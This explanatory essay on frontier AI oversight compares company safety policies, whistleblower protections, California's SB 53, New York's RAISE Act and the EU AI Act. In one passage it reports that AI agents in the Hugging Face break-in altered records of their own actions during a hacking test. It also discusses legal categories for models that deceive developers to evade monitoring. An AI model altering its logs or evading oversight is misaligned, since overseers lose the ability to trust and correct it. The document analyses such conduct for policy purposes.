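Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

This system for reporting breaches is well designed, but an employee who thinks a permitted release is reckless has no breach to report. The policy has also contained fewer firm promises since February, so fewer decisions can count as breaches. Fewer employees can now check for them, too. In February Anthropic promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has been required to show them to only 200 employees. Anthropic said that as the company grew, some of the material had become too sensitive to share widely.

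OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, has given its employees reason to be cautious. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The researchers wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that OpenAI had encouraged staff to consult independent safety organisations and that their own conduct had been within the norms of the time. They wrote that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

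A company is entitled to protect its secrets, but other employees may become more cautious whichever side is right, as they may after Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal. OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing down what staff may share, which organisations they may share it with, and who can approve an exception.

#### Acting together

A company can dismiss three people far more easily than 300. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In July, staff from several of the largest AI companies urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up (ABC11, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

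*AI Company Employees Should Unionize* goes further and argues that staff should organise. American labour law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. Many safety issues are also workplace issues, including audits, the size of safety teams and the prospect of AI replacing researchers. The essay's main argument is that top researchers are so hard to replace that a company would negotiate with a dozen of them even if the law didn't require it. Organised staff at different companies could also agree to refuse the same dangerous project, which would weaken the excuse that a competitor will do it anyway.

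The legal protection does not cover supervisors, which leaves out many senior researchers who manage teams. Employees still have bargaining power, though. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will decide they are the bad guys and leave.

Staff can also use that power against oversight. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees owned shares that were about to become much more valuable in a planned sale. The board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. A board that expects to stop a popular project therefore needs to explain its reasons to staff early, which the 2023 board did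 not do.

### Fixed rules and revisable ones

A fixed rule, like the stopping rule in a clinical trial, protects an organisation from its own later temptations. But a company writing a rule about AI in 2023 had to guess which abilities would be dangerous in 2026 and how to measure them.

Some of those guesses were poor. Anthropic's testers had to rush to meet its three-month testing interval, and the company's thresholds were vaguer than it had expected. Holding a company to a bad rule can waste effort that would have reduced risk elsewhere, and may lead staff to follow the rule's wording while ignoring its purpose.

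Revisable rules can fail when companies loosen them or let them become outdated. OpenAI promised to review the *Preparedness Framework* at least once a year, but the document was 17 months old and still out of date when Astra reached the Critical level.

Goals that a company sets and grades for itself are the most flexible. Anthropic's bug bounty programme pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and its roadmap included a goal to match all the programme's participants at finding them. The goal covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met it in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties for its biological weapons filters. That may be a real achievement, but an independent grader could still have asked about the chemical weapons filters.

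A company can get much of the benefit of both fixed and flexible rules by letting their technical content change while keeping the procedure for changing it fixed. The company could tighten a rule immediately, but to loosen one it would need the consent of someone who does not gain from the launch, such as Anthropic's trust, and would have to wait 60 days. The old rule would still apply to any model already under review. If that rule turned out to be harmful, the same outsider could grant an exception and publish the reason.

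Anthropic's policy allows a new version to take effect on the day the company publishes it. If the policy required a 60-day wait, the July change to the research threshold would have taken effect on September 6, and Anthropic would have had to use the threshold's previous definition in its August risk report. The company might have reached the same conclusion, but nobody could have suspected it of changing the definition to do so.

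## Review required by law

Anthropic can rewrite its own safety policy but not the law. A law can require a company to review its models, require it to follow its published policy, or let officials keep a model off the market. California and New York mainly require companies to follow their own policies. The European Union also requires a review, and its officials can have a model taken off the market.

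### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews these matters before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. But the law does not set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be, so a company can comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

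The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and explain the change four weeks later.

A developer must publish a transparency report for each new model by the day of release, and can include it in the system card. A large developer's report must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Large developers also assess the risks of using their models internally and send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. These summaries are confidential and are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. An earlier draft of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, but lawmakers removed that requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to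 $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Even a company certain of being caught could find the fine cheaper than delaying a product, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls the law's approach "trust but verify" because companies design their own safety practices and the government checks them, though so far the state has trusted companies more than it has checked them.

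Two newer laws may help. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Their effect on frontier AI will depend on how often the largest developers are audited and how much access auditors get.

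#### Incidents that companies must report

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 defines four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
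- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The rule on deception comes closest to applying, because the agents altered records of their own actions during a test meant to measure hacking. But it would apply only if this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge that.

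In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed a 2024 bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. It made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was doubtful that lawmakers could act in time.

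Officials have meanwhile turned to older laws. In an August 4 letter to OpenAI, state attorneys general (2026) wrote that the company may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI also relies on general law. Such cases can lead to penalties for harm a company has already caused, but they don't set a review procedure for it to follow beforehand.

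#### Whistleblowers

Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and does not have to show that the company broke a rule. The law therefore protects an employee who reports a reckless release even if the company's own policy permits it.

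Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

But the new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had removed protection from some workers, including contractors. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. SB 53 also protects reports only to particular recipients, which do not include outside safety organisations. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed for allegedly sharing information with such an organisation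 would therefore have had trouble relying on SB 53.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments aligned it with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amendments also give the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers.

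The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of frontier models, large developers and critical safety incidents, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. It is stricter in other respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. They must describe their safety practices "in detail" and send summaries of internal risks every three months, unless the state agrees to a longer interval. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act has no section on whistleblowers.

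A large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models. Officials could act against a company that failed to file, but the requirement does not let them reject a model because it is dangerous.

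### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As adopted, it presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers may show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

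Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company must carry out a full review before putting a model on the market. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable by criteria it has set in advance. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the review. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it defines, such as a certain amount of training or a new group of users. The Code therefore covers training and internal use, but a company that never put a particular model on the market might never have to give it a full review.

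The Code also requires a company to describe the safeguards it would need at each level of danger and to estimate when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far. This information could have helped with GPT-6 Astra. The company must send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. A developer may also have to reassess its framework after a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model. The Hugging Face break-in could therefore have prompted reviews at other developers as well as OpenAI.

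Companies that sign the Code report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025). They send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines a serious incident with finished AI systems in mind, so the definition may fit a bare model poorly. LawAI argues that regulators should interpret the definition in light of its purpose, because a purely literal reading could defeat the point of the reporting rule.

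Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from frontier AI developers, obtain access to their models and have those models recalled (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under the EU AI Act, it can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people, including contractors, who report violations of the Act.

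| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Main method** | Makes companies follow their own policies | Same as California | Requires a review, using the company's own criteria |
| **Internal use** | Part of the framework; confidential summaries | Same, on a schedule the state must accept | Lighter tests at trigger points |
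| **Incident reports** | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| **Whistleblowers** | Certain safety staff; others under general law | No section of its own | EU directive |
| **Power to stop a dangerous model** | None | None | Recall from the market |

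A recall can protect future customers, but it can't undo a break-in during testing or retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 shows how hard it can be to enforce a policy that a company wrote itself. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* called for extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models at that level, and the group found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

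OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it needed the safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with the ability to work alone over long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had not shown such autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxy tests.

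The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world in tests of autonomous work, so OpenAI could not be sure that the new one lacked the ability. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous.

The critics have the better argument about timing. If a company can wait until the day it releases a model to explain what its rule means, the rule gives little protection against the temptation to release. If OpenAI's explanation changed the meaning of its framework, OpenAI should also have published a modified version with a justification. Ambiguity may not help OpenAI much in court, since SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, though a judge would still have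 to decide what the framework required.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something "some have claimed", and no fine appears to have followed.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On May 28, three months after the complaint, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain called the new framework a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*, and pointed out that OpenAI can be fined under SB 53 for failing to follow the new framework but not the older one.

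| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale of harm** | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| **Risks** | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Adds radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation and wider loss of control |
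| **Internal models** | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for the risk of getting around oversight |
| **Highest danger level** | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | No explicit halt; no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| **Outside experts** | Third-party evaluations and safeguard tests | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |

The criticism is right about several important promises, but the newer framework is not weaker in every respect. It covers much smaller disasters and more kinds of harm. For example, OpenAI defines a top tier for loss of control, in which a model can work alone for long periods and nobody can reliably detect it evading human control, though OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control scale exploratory. For cyberattacks, the top tier closely follows the older framework's definition of Critical.

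The framework's promises are weakest at the stages where OpenAI's 2026 incidents happened. Risk assessment "may take place" during development, and OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework doesn't require work to stop if it isn't. It also doesn't list the safeguards that each tier requires. The public document is a summary for EU purposes, so the version the AI Office sees may go further. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, which suggests that compliance shaped the document.

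Legal liability is a plausible reason for this caution. If the law accepts a framework without a particular promise, a company gains little by adding it and could be fined for breaking it. Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its own safety policy, with one document for SB 53 and another for its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as evidence that companies will prepare one document for the law and another for real use.

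OpenAI had another reason to write a second framework. The laws apply above fixed amounts of computing power and use particular definitions of harm, but OpenAI wanted to keep developing its own definitions. The timing fits both reasons, and the public record does not show how much each influenced the decision.

Despite the separation, the law can still apply to the older promises in some cases. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI said it was following the *Preparedness Framework* while knowing it was not, the attorney general might have a case. But breaking a voluntary promise would not by itself violate the law. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to promise less by making the most important promises legal requirements, such as a review before internal use and a halt when safeguards are inadequate.

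### Federal bills and Amodei's principles

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

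Amodei's outline for legislation has five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarise:

1. Companies would assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
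3. Companies would host embedded assessors.
4. Companies would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a more capable model to build its successors.
5. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safety.

| Proposal | Stages it would reach | Power to block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluation of frontier models | Dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
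| **MONITOR Act** (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before release | Release without approval | Approval may come after months of internal use |
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Work inside companies; the pace at which abilities grow | Dangerous models, and growth that is too fast | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
| **Amodei's principles** | Training, internal use and release | Training and deployment | An outline, not a bill |

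The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could have been such a third party, and approval before release would not have protected it. The FRONTIER Act's regulator could block a model, but without binding standards, the regulator would have to explain case by case why each model was too dangerous, and developers would have little guidance for planning.

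In June, Amodei had already called for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called at the time for regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. The November principles also cover training and the pace of development. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness.

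Rep. Greg Casar considers this inadequate and has a bill with Sen. Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi supports the principles but doubts that requiring risk reports would achieve much unless someone can reject a bad one. A company that wanted to get around the requirement could cover every heading in its report and still reveal very little.

A regulator's power to block a model also depends on what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an earlier federal framework that would have required the US government's AI standards centre to test models before release. The centre could not have blocked a model, and a developer could have proceeded with release if testing missed the deadline. Under such a rule, an understaffed regulator approves models by default.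 If a missed deadline blocked release instead, understaffing would delay safe models, and companies would have a good reason to lobby for a larger regulator.

### Objections to legal review

#### Cost

Complying with current laws costs a large developer little compared with training a frontier model. Most large developers already publish system cards, which California and New York accept as transparency reports. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that the $500 million revenue threshold spares them the burden of compliance. Their objection has some merit, because any developer above the computing threshold must publish basic information and report incidents, although SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. The burden of compliance is a stronger objection to mandatory waits and approvals, which would delay products that turn out to be safe.

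#### Rules that go out of date

Singer and colleagues write that lawmakers who act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Computing thresholds, for example, can become outdated. If better methods halved the computing power needed for training each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and SB 53 would no longer cover it.

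California requires an annual review of the definitions, but the department responsible can only recommend changes. New York's regulator can write rules itself, which should be faster. Most of the federal SAFE AI Act would start after 18 months, about three times as long as OpenAI took to go from its first High cyber model to its warning about Critical abilities. Lawmakers could bring in simple duties immediately, such as reporting escapes, and give the regulator longer to develop tests.

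#### Protection for the largest companies

Rules can favour companies that already have lawyers, evaluators and spare computing power. Anthropic has also begun following parts of the framework it wants the law to impose, so its rivals would have more to change. That does not make the requirements wrong, and a law would also bind the companies least willing to adopt them voluntarily. An employee of Google DeepMind, quoted by The Next Web, argued that only the leaders are in a position to ease off and asked whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

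The government can reduce the burden on newcomers by testing models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. It would also spare a new company the expense of finding and paying a licensed evaluator.

#### Competition with China

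President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei replies that the United States can instead protect its lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and preventing the theft or copying of models. American companies could then be more careful without losing that lead.

The reply is reasonable as long as those controls work and the lead is longer than the delay. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has warned that open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind. If the lead were six months, a rule that caused a single two-month delay would leave four months, but one that delayed every new generation by two months could use up the lead after three generations. The lead would shrink less if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would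 slow down too.

Reporting incidents and giving assessors access take little time away from development, so fear of falling behind China is a poor reason to reject these requirements. That fear is a better reason to be careful about long mandatory waits, and to seek similar limits from China before extending the waits.
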